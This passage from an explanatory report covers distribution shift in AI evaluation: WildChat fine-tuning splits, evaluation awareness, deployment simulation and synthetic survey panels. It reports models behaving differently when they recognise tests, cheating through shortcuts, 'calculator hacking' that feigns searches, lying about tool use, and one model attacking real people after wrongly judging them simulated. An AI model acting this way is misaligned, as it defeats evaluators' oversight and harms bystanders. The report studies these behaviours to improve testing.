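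They fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. For each split, they also trained an "oracle" on prompts from the same group as the evaluation prompts. GPT-4o then judged which of the two models gave better answers to 100 evaluation prompts. They measured the shift in prompts with MAUVE, a score close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

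| Difference between groups | Splits | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate was 73%, which the paper calls a large performance drop. Both models answered the same new prompts, so the figure shows how often training on matching prompts would have produced a better answer. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%. Like relative regret, it doesn't show whether a model's own error rate rose between its old prompts and the new ones.

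The size of the shift also predicted the loss poorly. Prompts differed least between types of user, yet models lost to the oracle twice as often in those comparisons as in the comparisons over time. One likely reason is that the oracles in the time comparisons also trained on earlier months, so each oracle and the model compared with it had learned from similar prompts. Within the time comparisons, both the shift and the loss tended to grow with the gap between training and evaluation. Language may explain part of the difference between places, because the paper's sample prompt from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

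### When a test is recognisable

Reweighting also requires overlap, and prompts written as tests may look nothing like real ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own earlier runs and had it classify each as a test or real use. For each kind of traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

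Overlap is therefore poor. If 1.1% of test cases and 94.6% of real conversations are classified as real use, and the analyst reweights on this classification alone, each test case classified as real use gets a weight of 94.6/1.1 = 86. A thousand test cases then have an effective sample size of about 12. If the classifier recognises every test case as a test, no weights can make the test represent real use.

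Like the text in the corner of a hospital scan, a recognisable format does harm only if it affects the model's output, and there is some evidence that it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line is part of the input, so the model's output distribution given the complete input hasn't changed. But an analyst who records only the task will see a conditional shift, because the cheating rate on the same task is 34% without the line and 7% with it.

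Developers report that signs of test awareness are common. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had been modest so far. Anthropic noted that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put such awareness into words, so counting explicit remarks will underestimate it.

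Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, therefore also uses readings of the model's internal states. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, a judge model classified Mythos 5.2 as having treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no information about how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

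Without that information, an analyst can't correct the test results. Suppose that 1% of the audits showed serious misconduct, and that test awareness made no difference in the other 57% of transcripts. If any choice in the 43% might have gone the other way in real use, the misconduct rate in the same situations without test cues could be anywhere from 0 to 44%.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not always behave better. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the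 model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A lack of bad behaviour is harder to interpret and "does not establish reliability across settings", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Tests drawn from real traffic

One way to restore overlap is to test a new model on prompts that users sent to the old one. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation:

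1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model label each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. In 13 cases, the rate of harmful content in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic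 scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others. A forecaster could do well by assuming that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the categories where the rate changed substantially, it beat the assumption in 8 of 11. Williams and colleagues revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

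They also split the forecasting error into two parts. They measured the effect of a different mix of prompts by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period. They measured the effect of the test environment by comparing simulated replies to GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real replies. This second difference is a conditional shift given the recorded conversation, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same but the surrounding software and tools differ.

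The environment caused most of the largest errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Some of this was an engineering problem. The researchers had generated the replies with different software from the live product, and they have since fixed that. Tools are harder to reproduce. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so for coding tasks inside OpenAI a second model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating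 model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Samples of real traffic also have gaps. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, software that calls the model directly and conversations with attachments. Old conversations can't show what people will ask once a model has new abilities. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1 million.

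Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the public WildChat dataset as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting rates of misbehaviour differed from those in real use by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool use, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

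### Language models standing in for survey respondents

Some companies use a language model to predict how people would answer a survey. They describe a customer's age, income and other characteristics, then ask the model what that customer would buy. The model's fixed output distribution doesn't help here, because the target outcome is a person's answer and nothing ensures that the model will answer as people do.

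Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish a panel that represents the wrong people (covariate shift) from one that gives the wrong answers for the right people (conditional shift). They propose three checks:

- **Overlap:** Reweight the synthetic panel to match the real customers. An effective sample size above 10% of the panel is adequate, and one below 1% is a reason to abandon the panel.
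- **Calibration:** In each subgroup, fit a line that predicts real answers from synthetic ones. The slope should be between 0.5 and 1.5.
- **Stability:** Have several language models rank the subgroups. A rank correlation above 0.8 is good, and one below 0.5 is a reason to stop.

Only the calibration check uses people's answers, so Tigre and Souto never accept a panel on the other two checks alone. For example, the language model Falcon-40B received the profiles of 2,286 respondents to the American National Election Studies, so the effective sample size was 95% of the panel. But on a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings of the Democratic Party were 18.7 points too low for Democrats and 3.0 points too high for Republicans. The calibration slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.27, and conditional shift accounted for about 97% of the error.

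The stability check did not detect the problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order, though this is not a demanding test with only three groups. For Democrats, their average ratings of the Democratic Party were 90, 84 and 55 respectively, while the real average was 73.

A second dataset paired 2,058 Americans with "digital twins", versions of GPT-4.1-mini given each person's earlier survey answers. For 40 grocery products, 43.1% of the twins' answers were to buy, compared with 44.1% of the people's, with slopes between 0.80 and 0.93 across subgroups. On questions about anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, the correlation between twins and people was only 0.34 to 0.50. Good calibration on purchases therefore does not guarantee good results on other questions.

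The calibration check can miss a constant error. If every synthetic answer is 20 points too high, the slope is still exactly 1, so an analyst should also compare the averages in each subgroup. Some of the reported slopes are also hard to reconcile. They were 0.21 to 0.28 for a target group of people earning at least $75,000, but 0.87 to 0.90 within the separate income groups of the full sample.

Tigre and Souto withdrew an earlier method of correcting synthetic answers after finding that its adjustment for conditional shift cancelled out algebraically. Their new method is a doubly robust estimator for surveys in which some people don't respond. It requires a list of everyone invited and real answers from those who do respond, and it uses the language model's prediction as another input for estimating the missing answers. To test it, they hid some of the real answers in the election data.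 When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, the average error was below 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the error was 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1% of runs.
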